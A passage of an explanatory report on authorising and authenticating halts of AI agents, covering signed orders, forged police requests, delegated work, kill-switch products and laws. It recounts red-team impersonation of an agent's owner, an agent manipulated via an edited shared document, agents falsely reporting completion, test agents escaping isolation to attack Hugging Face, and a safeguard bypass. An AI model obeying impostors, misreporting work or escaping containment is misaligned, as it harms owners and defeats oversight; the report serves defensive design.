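The rule about holders is asymmetric for the same reason as the rule about agents. If a colleague's login appears to have been stolen, waiting for approval to block it could be disastrous. But the engineer at Messer locked out his fellow administrators, so the software should prevent any one person from suspending a holder's access once only three active holders remain.

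### Anyone, or always two

A platform could instead let anyone halt an agent, as anyone can stop an escalator. This works best when bystanders can see the danger and the machine stops safely. Perez describes an AI agent that has let an oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. Such equipment should have a manual stop that needs no password.

When anyone can use a stop control, some people misuse it, even if they have to be there in person. A British rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. An online control would also be open to people on other continents with automated programs. If open access stopped each of the 95 harmful agents in the earlier example five minutes sooner, it would save $4.75 million. About 158 extra wrongful pauses at $30,000 each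 would cancel that saving, and one person with a short script could order that many in a minute. It makes more sense to let strangers report an agent and let a holder decide whether to halt it, as refinery workers recommend a shutdown to the operator.

Owners, unlike strangers, should normally be able to pause their own agents without asking the platform. For agents built into business software, IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should be able to stop them. There is little reason to let only one of them pause an agent, because either may notice the danger first. Both need a fallback, though, because the customer still has to get the work done while the agent is paused.

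Requiring two people for everything is simpler to explain and gives a lone insider the least power. It suits platforms whose agents do slow work, because a half-hour delay rarely matters there, and platforms whose agents keep people alive, because a wrongful pause could do harm far beyond any threshold in the table. It is a poor fit for a payments platform unless the platform also changes how quickly payments become final.

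Perez suggests requiring an interval between certain instructions and their irreversible effects, such as holding a transfer before it settles. If a platform held every large transfer for ten minutes and could cancel it during that time, the harm per minute, *H*, would fall close to zero, and waiting five minutes for a second person to approve pausing an agent would do almost no harm. Customers would have to accept slower payments, and the hold would not stop a hijacked agent from reading private data and sending it away in the meantime.

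## How to tell that a halt order is genuine

Rules about who may halt an agent only work if the platform can recognise those people. Suppose the company that hosts agent 4471 receives a message from someone claiming to be the supermarket's head of security, who wants the agent halted at once. The company has to check three things separately: whether the sender is who he claims to be, whether he is entitled to give this order, and whether the order is unaltered and current. Someone may have changed the agent's number on the way, or sent last month's order again.

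A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The real head of security may have no authority over an agent that belongs to another firm, and an order that was proper in November could leave the shelves empty if someone sent it again at Christmas.

### An agent that accepted an impostor

The case Perez recounts, of a stranger who took an owner's name, comes from a two-week experiment. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine, on which it could run commands, and could use email and the chat service Discord. It could also edit its own instructions. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings.

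One agent, Ash, belonged to Chris and used the language model Kimi K2.5. A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred him to Chris. The researcher then changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps the same identifier when its display name changes. Ash noticed that the identifier was still the researcher's and refused again.

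The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its warnings about him, and it accepted him as the owner based on his name and tone. On his instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of dealing with people. He was also able to change its name and reassign administrative access. It is less clear whether Ash shut down. The case summary lists a shutdown among the orders it obeyed, but the screenshot caption describes it only as preparing to shut down.

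Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent identifier into the agent's standing instructions, so it is available in every channel. They consider this a partial remedy, because the identifier is valid only on Discord, and an agent that works across many services may have nothing equally stable to compare. Ash could also edit its own instructions, so someone might persuade it to replace the owner's identifier with their own.

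This single test of one agent shows that an agent can refuse an impostor in one conversation and obey him in the next. The researchers were looking for failures, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. It doesn't show how often agents accept impostors or whether a different model would have done better.

### Keeping the decision away from the model

In both channels, a language model had to judge who was speaking. It had a reliable way to tell in the first but used an unreliable one in the second. A halt order should instead go to the program that runs the agent, so the model doesn't need to read it. The channel that carries the order should authenticate the sender, meaning that it checks their identity before the order takes effect.

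This also protects the real owner. A model that has learned to distrust people who claim to be Chris may refuse Chris himself. If thieves have hijacked the agent by feeding it false instructions, its judgement of whether the owner's order is genuine can't be trusted.

A model may accept an order to stop but be unable to carry it out. In another test, a researcher pressed Ash to leave a Discord server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it, because it could not halt its own processing. Shapira and colleagues also found that agents sometimes reported a task as complete when it wasn't. The surrounding program should therefore also confirm that an agent has stopped.

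False orders can also come from other agents. A researcher got an agent called Ash to adopt a shared document as its rules, then edited the document to tell Ash to make other agents shut down. Ash tried to persuade them to do so. If an agent treats any convincing message as a halt order, any other agent that can message it could halt it.

### What a signed order contains

The usual way to authenticate an order is a digital signature. It uses the same pair of matching numbers as a hardware security key: Maria's device keeps one number secret, and the company has the other on file. A signed halt would work roughly like this:

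1. Maria enters the order. The tool records the agent's number, the command, her permanent account identifier, the time, an expiry time and a random number that it has never used before.
2. Her device computes a signature from this text and the secret number.
3. The halt program checks the signature with the number on file for Maria's account. If anyone has altered a single digit of the order, the check fails.
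4. The program looks up whether that account may pause that agent today.
5. It checks that the order has not expired and that the random number is new.
6. It stops the agent and sends Maria a signed receipt.

The third step covers who sent the order and whether it was altered, the fourth covers whether the sender was entitled to give it, and the fifth covers whether it is still current. The company must look up Maria's powers by her permanent identifier, not her name, because she may change her name or be replaced by another Maria. It should never give an old identifier to a new person.

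Expiry and the random number prevent a replay, in which an attacker copies a genuine order and sends it again. The attacker doesn't need Maria's secret number, since her signature on the old order is still valid. If orders expire after two minutes, an older copy is useless, and the random number prevents a second use within the two minutes. Replaying a resume order could be worse than replaying a halt order, because it might restart an agent that thieves still control. A resume order should therefore name the specific pause it ends.

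A short expiry can cause a halt to fail. If the clock on Maria's computer is five minutes slow, all her orders will have expired by the time they arrive. The tool has to alert her immediately, and it should take the time from a shared, reliable clock.

Some people, such as an owner who has lost his key, will have a good reason to request a halt but no registered key. The company can verify their requests by calling them back on a number it already holds, never on one given in the message. In 2020, employees at Twitter could have used the same check to expose the callers posing as Twitter's IT department.

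| Check | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | Someone who copies a name | Someone who has taken over the account |
| Signature | A forged or altered order | A stolen key, or a holder who was bribed or deceived |
| List of powers | A real person who exceeds his authority | A mistake in the list |
| Expiry and random number | A replayed order | A new order signed with a stolen key |
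| Call to a known number | A message from a hacked email account | A dishonest official |

### Forged requests in the name of the police

Orders from outside are harder to check, because the company did not issue the sender's login and may never have dealt with the sender. Criminals have exploited this with emergency data requests. Police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get a customer's details, but they can ask for them without one if they say somebody's life is in danger. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, reported that hackers were breaking into police and government email accounts and using them to send such requests. One seller charged $100 to $250 per request.

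Discord answered at least one request sent from a compromised police account. The company told KrebsOnSecurity that it had checked the source and confirmed that the account was genuine, but later learned that someone had compromised it. The check had worked as intended, but it established only which account had sent the request, not who was using it.

Hackers also deceived Apple and Meta, which gave them customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in mid-2021, according to three people cited in Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022). South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials* reported that the campaign lasted months and may have begun as early as January 2021. Apple pointed to its guidelines, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Apple And Meta Shared Data With Hackers*, which say it may contact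 the officer's supervisor to confirm that a request is legitimate. This check is optional, so whoever is handling the request must decide whether to make it just after reading that a person could die.

Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told KrebsOnSecurity that there is no validated list of the people entitled to make these requests, and that the system is only as secure as the least secure officer's email account. The United States alone has roughly 18,000 police organisations. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 83%.

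Digital signatures would help with part of this. In July 2021, a group of US senators introduced a bill that would require courts to digitally sign certain orders, including orders to remove online content. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the senators were responding to people who had used forged court orders, often with a judge's signature copied and pasted, to take down legitimate websites and reviews. Those forgeries are the nearest precedent for using a fake official order to halt an AI agent. The bill would probably not have stopped the emergency requests, however, because they don't come from a court.

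*Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests* (Schneier, 2024) relays an FBI warning that hackers with police accounts were still obtaining private data. TechSpot cites a review by Kodex in which more than 80% of listed companies still accepted police requests by email. Kodex sells a secure portal for such requests, so it gains from the finding. A portal can monitor for unusual behaviour, but TechSpot also relays a hacker's claim that his group had used stolen police accounts on Kodex's own portal before Kodex locked them out. The group also claimed to be negotiating to rent a deputy's access. A deputy who agreed would presumably confirm a false request when the company rang him.

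### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was genuine. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a US official confirmed the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke that evening to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said the order meant that the company could not have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

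*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government made its first demand by phone at 1 p.m., giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained national security threat. A fraudster would also set a short deadline and give no details, so a company can't judge such a call by how it sounds. Anthropic had better evidence that the demand was genuine, because officials had already spent hours that day asking it to withdraw the model.

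The dispute was over legal authority and evidence. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to the models. Harvard Law Review describes it as an "is informed" notice, a letter that tells one company it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department has often sent these notices to firms that sell semiconductors to China. But a chatbot's user receives an answer, not the model, and Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether that counts as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of the law unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the authority plausible but the facts unclear.

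In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the department which rule it had relied on and whether it had followed the required process of consulting other agencies and notifying the public. S&P Global (2026) reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. His answer does not settle whether the law allowed the department to act without one.

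The government appears to have relied on a report that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Officials also reportedly feared unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026). *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials claimed Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the halt order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

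Anthropic replied that the letter contained no specifics and that the demonstration was trivial. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique produced working attack code for only one vulnerability, and that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same code. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders ask.

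The two sides disagree about what a harmless breach proves. The government's case is strongest if any way past the safeguards suggests that a worse one exists. Anthropic answers that it set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a user can get some blocked requests through without coming near anything dangerous. On the public evidence, Anthropic is probably right that this demonstration gave attackers nothing new, though the company ran the comparison itself and the government may have known more than it disclosed.

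Later events support either reading. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but rejects harmless requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" on the risks when he cleared Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June. The government lifted the remaining controls four days later.

A signature could not have resolved this dispute, but it would have helped if the order had stated its legal basis, the evidence and an end date, instead of applying until further notice. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It is drafting a scale for the severity of such breaches with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a breach adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps,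 how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it.

The commentator thezvi thinks the government's case was nonsense but still argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials first asked and disputed the request afterwards. That is sensible when a company knows the official and the official's authority is at least plausible, because the company can restore the service later. But if companies complied with anyone who sounded official, forgers could get services shut down too.

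### When there is no time to check

Most of the checks take almost no time, which matters because delaying a halt by minutes can be harmful. A computer can verify a signature, look up an account and compare two times in well under a second, so holders and owners with registered keys are delayed only by the moment it takes to touch the device. These quick checks depend on registering keys in advance, which a platform can also do for the authorities it expects to hear from.

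A halt order takes longest to check when it comes from a stranger who says it is urgent. Suppose calling him back takes ten minutes and, as in the invented figures used earlier, a hijacked agent does $10,000 of harm a minute while an idle one costs its owner $500 a minute. Waiting for the call would cost $100,000 if the order is genuine, and pausing the agent during the call would cost $5,000 if it is false. Pausing first is therefore cheaper unless false orders outnumber genuine ones by more than 20 to 1. Companies that receive emergency data requests can't comply first and undo it later, because they can't take the data back if the call shows that the request was forged.

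The ratio could exceed 20 to 1 if forgers learned that any urgent message triggers a pause. The holder on duty should therefore decide whether to pause an agent, and should pause each agent only once on an unverified request. If the call shows that the request was forged, the agent can restart immediately.

Platform staff should confirm a request to halt a whole fleet by phone before acting on it. Halting 5,000 agents for ten minutes would cost $25 million, and if thieves had taken over that many, the staff would probably see other signs of it.

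An attacker might also disable the verification system so that it rejects genuine orders, so the platform's break-glass access must not depend on that system.

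## Who can halt agents today, and what the law requires

The company that hosts agent 4471 can check every halt order it receives, but other companies can also stop the agent. The supermarket can switch it off directly. The agent also relies on a language model, a set of credentials and the haulage firms' booking systems, which different companies run. Staff at any of these companies can stop part of the agent's work, so each company has its own administrative tool and its own people who can use it.

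### Where an agent can be stopped

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. The table groups the main halting points by company and adds the issuers of credentials and the registries where others can find agents.

| Who | What its staff can do | What may carry on |
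|---|---|---|
| Deploying company (the supermarket) | Switch off the program, or cut its access to a tool | Work already handed to others; the program may also find another tool |
| Model provider | Stop answering the agent's requests | The program, and commands it has already sent |
| Host | Shut down the program's server | The model, and any copy of the program elsewhere |
| Identity issuer | Revoke the agent's credentials | Work that other services have already accepted |
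| Registry | Remove the agent's listing | Requests from anyone who already has its address |
| Services it calls | Refuse its requests | Everything it does elsewhere |

Cutting the electricity to halt an agent stops only the equipment on that supply, and it can corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were among about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into computers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to defend itself, but it could only shut the agents out of its own systems. Only OpenAI could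 switch them off, and it didn't yet know they were responsible.

The agents had coordinated through a shared store of software components that OpenAI intended them to read but not change. Perez notes that this store was another place to interrupt them, and that none of the laws he examined covers it.

### One target or many

A single company with power over every site could order a complete halt more easily, but its tool would be the most valuable target on the network. CrowdStrike (2026), a US security company, says that its software runs on hundreds of millions of devices, and it now sells a tool for stopping agents. Each customer presumably controls only its own agents, but someone who got into CrowdStrike's own systems might reach those of many customers. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

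Dividing agents among several hosts limits the worst case. Suppose each host has 30 holders and, as in the earlier illustration, a 3% chance each year that someone corrupts or deceives at least one of them. If one host runs all 5,000 agents, there is a 3% chance that an attacker can halt them all. If ten hosts run 500 each, the chance that an attacker can halt the agents on at least one host rises to 26%, but each such host exposes only 500 agents. The average is 150 wrongly halted agents a year in both cases, but with ten hosts the incidents are smaller and more frequent.

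An agent that depends on several companies at once doesn't get this benefit. If six companies can each stop agent 4471, the chance that at least one has a compromised holder is 17%. But a genuine halt may need all six to act, and if each acts in time nine times out of ten, all six do so only 53% of the time. Adding companies can therefore make both wrongful and failed halts more common, because one dishonest holder can stop the deliveries and one slow company can leave a hijacked agent partly running.

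The supermarket won't always need all six companies. If thieves are after its money, the bank can protect it by refusing the agent's payments, whatever the other five do.

Independent companies are hard to coordinate when nobody can compel them. Antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers formed a coalition against the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in November 2008. Perez quotes a participant who recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have left. Perez proposes binding everyone needed for a halt to a plan before the agent starts work. For agent 4471, the plan might have the bank block payments first, the identity issuer then revoke the credentials, and the host finally shut down the program after saving the logs.

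Perez would also let a supervising agency order computing providers and model hosts to interrupt specified activity in an emergency. He acknowledges that spreading this authority gives impostors more people to impersonate, so these orders would need authentication too.

Some researchers propose processors that stop unless someone periodically renews their permission to run. This would help against an agent that resists a halt. But whoever renews that permission could stop every agent on those processors by letting it lapse, which is far more power than Maria has.

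### Why delegated work survives a halt

Even a halt at the right site can miss work that the agent has passed on. Suppose agent 4471 asks a scheduling agent at a haulage firm for 12 lorries, and the firm's system reserves them and queues the request. Maria then halts agent 4471. Her screen correctly shows that the task is cancelled, the program has ended and the credential no longer works, but the firm still sends the lorries.

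Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of these confirmations is enough:

| Confirmation | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Task cancelled | A service accepted or attempted the cancellation | Subtasks and queued messages take effect |
| Program ended | One program stopped | Timers, tasks and credentials elsewhere remain active |
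| Credential revoked | The issuer no longer accepts that credential | Credentials derived from it still work, and accepted jobs finish |
| Nothing outstanding at one service | That service has closed its own work | A message arrives from another service |

Two widely used standards are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents send each other work. Both treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to honour, so neither guarantees that the work will stop. This is sensible, because a remote job may already be past the point where anyone can stop it.

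Maria could try to halt everything that agent 4471 had contacted, but the haulage firm's scheduling agent may also work for another supermarket, whose bookings would then be wrongly halted. If she leaves the scheduling agent running, it may complete agent 4471's order under its general authority to book lorries.

Zhu and Wang's solution ends one permission across all the services it has reached. Applied to the lorries, it works roughly like this:

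1. The system records that agent 4471's permission has ended and issues no new tasks or credentials under it.
2. Each service blocks anything that depends on that permission, at the point where an action would become final.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before the block and what is still open.
4. A coordinator matches the messages sent against those received, so that none goes missing between two services.
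5. Shared work continues only if another customer's current permission is sufficient by itself.
6. The system reports that the permission is fully closed, that some work is still live, or that it can't tell.

The last step matters because a service that doesn't reply counts as unknown. Maria's screen should show the same three results, instead of a green tick as soon as one program ends.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 17 cases, all of which came out as expected. Two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and one that ended the permission without blocking anything at the services, let through an action the agent had already scheduled. Two runs with the blocks rejected it, as did one run that involved a restart and one with an outdated process. But Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves and connected no real providers, so the tests support the design's logic more than its practicality.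 If a single haulage firm can't install a block or report what it has accepted, the result stays unknown. The method also doesn't recall lorries that have already left.

The faster an agent works, the more it can do before a halt takes effect. Expiring credentials limit how long it can continue, but an agent that takes ten actions a second with a 60-second credential can still take up to 600 after someone tries to stop it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites work by Parakhin that limits the number of actions instead, so an agent with a 20-action credential can take at most 20, however fast it works. Parakhin reports a 120-fold reduction in unauthorised actions compared with time limits.

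This has a drawback that the comparison leaves out. At ten actions a second, the agent would need a new credential every two seconds, and it would stop whenever the issuer was unavailable. An attacker could therefore halt many agents by taking the issuer offline.

Halting the agent also does not settle what should happen to information it has already passed on. Tallam, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, asks what happens to results an agent has derived from data if someone withdraws access to that data midway. Another agent may already have used those results in a report, and no credential protects the report.

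### What today's products offer

CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. Security teams can use the switch to end an agent's program where it runs, stop it from restarting and cut off its access to the company's network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

Verdict reports that the button is part of Falcon Guardian, a product that keeps a live list of a company's agents and who deployed them. According to SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents*, the list covers Windows and macOS. Falcon Guardian should therefore help with an agent on an employee's laptop, but it may not reach work the agent has delegated to another company. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did.

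JetStream Security released a product with the same name in July. It is designed to stop one agent without affecting others, and its halts are reversible. For each action, it records the time, the person who requested it, the agent that carried it out and the employee accountable for that agent, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*. If the record works as described, investigators would have more than the single line about Maria.

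Cybernews's coverage of the CrowdStrike launch and Help Net Security's coverage of the JetStream launch mainly describe what the halt button does. Neither mentions whether customers can restrict the button to particular employees, cap the number of halts or require a second approval to halt a whole fleet. Buyers should look for these controls in the documentation before they give anyone access. JetStream buyers should also ask who can reverse a halt.

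Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard of 2022 deals more directly with the people who can halt a system. It requires developers to make sure that those overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it, according to Perez. Developers must also describe how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every user. These requirements help honest overseers avoid mistakes but don't address deliberate misuse of the power to halt a system.

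### Stop requirements in force

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, Vietnam's law on AI and a Californian law on labelling AI content. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws apply to an AI system while it is running. The other four can be narrow. For example, the Californian law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer modifies a system so that it can no longer label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

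None of the stop provisions in these seven laws requires a second person to approve a halt. None specifies how to check that an order is genuine, who may restart the system, or on what evidence.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to include a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The people the deploying company assigns to oversee the system can use it, but public authorities cannot. Article 26 requires these overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but an overseer who meets these requirements could still be bribed.

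Article 14(5) of the Act also sets a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The company using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Requiring separate verification makes the rule stricter than an ordinary second signature, since it should keep the first person from influencing the second. The rule applies only to acting on a match, so one overseer can still stop the system alone, which fits the case for letting one person pause an agent.

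JetStream's announcement was premature in claiming that the Act "now requires" a way to halt high-risk systems safely. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review. An agent that books lorries probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

When the duties do apply, they may fall on a company that can't fulfil them. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's obligations, even if another company still runs the model. The original provider must then give the new one information and reasonable technical access, but the Act ties this help mainly to certifying the system and doesn't require the original provider to help stop it.

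In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can order a halt when it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in a real emergency. Spreading the power also makes orders easier to forge, because a company would need reliable contacts at every agency to check them, and the law doesn't make clear whether calling back to check is good cause for delay.

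Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. China's 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots require providers to limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat, and to keep the relevant records. Those records could help expose a wrongful halt as well as the original threat.

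The United States has no federal law on halting a running AI system, and the June 2026 directive relied on export controls. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September covers audits and internal controls but not halts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report serious incidents but do not give the officials who receive the reports power to stop the system.

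### The American bills of 2026

The closest the United States has come to such a law is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in Congress on 23 July. It would apply to AI systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users or a particular account, and shut the system down.

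After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers, but would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include conduct that nobody intended and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage, a system concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism, and a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The last category could cover a fairly ordinary malfunction, so the requirement that the order be proportionate would be an important limit.

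The company would carry out the government's order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. This limits the damage from a stolen government login, because the thief would still have to convince the company's staff. But the bill doesn't specify how staff should recognise a genuine order, which of them may carry it out or whether a second employee must agree.

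The bill does more to restrain the officials. They must report each order to Congress and verify that the company complied. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but must keep the system halted in the meantime. If the department hasn't answered within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. But orders have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting the system, so a mistaken halt could last until a court intervened.

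A company that defied an order could also pay up to $20 million a day, while the bill provides no penalty for an official who issued a wrongful one. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to comply before checking whether an order was real, which would help anyone who forged one.

Interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down a system is itself a covered incident, and the wording isn't limited to interference by the AI. An employee bribed to ignore a halt order might therefore trigger the government's emergency powers. Halting a properly working system for a bribe would trigger them only if the halt caused harm that met another definition of a covered incident.

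The bill also doesn't count a technical fault as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that first learns its stop button doesn't work when it tries to use it in an emergency could still avoid a penalty by repairing it within that time.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, told Reason that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also expects companies to meet only the government's minimum standard. The bill has no expiry date, which supports his first concern, but Congress could add one. His second concern applies to almost any safety standard, and an untested or missing stop button is hardly better than one that meets only the minimum.

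The bill may not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside structured testing, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of an unreleased model. On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

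The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have required a companion chatbot to stop conversing with a user who showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The bill therefore specified who could end a halt, although the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator.

### Rules for the switch and rules for its holder

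| Law or bill | Status | Must a means of stopping exist? | Who can halt or order a halt | Conditions on the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Yes | The deploying company's overseers | Competence, training and authority |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | Only recommended | Head of any central agency | None |
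| Vietnam, Law on AI | In force | Implied | Developers, providers and state agencies | None |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Yes | The company; Homeland Security by order | None for company staff; consultation and review for officials |
| California, PAUSE Act | Not enacted | Yes | The software, automatically | A human moderator must review before it resumes |

Lawmakers have some reason to address the technical means of stopping agents before the question of who may use them. Perez's incident data include 35 cases in which an agentic system caused harm and someone could have stopped it if the means or the authority had existed. The technical means were missing in 30 of these cases and the legal authority in only five. The sample is small, and whether a stop had been feasible was hard to judge. The two language models that classified the incidents agreed on this only 60% of the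 time. Still, the data suggest that many operators of such systems have no working way to stop them, and rules about who may do so are of no use until they have one.

When a company installs a shutdown switch to comply with the law, outsiders can bribe or deceive the people who control it. General security standards, such as NIST's controls on least privilege and dual authorization, address this risk, but private companies can mostly ignore them. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The department could use those standards to apply NIST's controls to the people who hold the switch.
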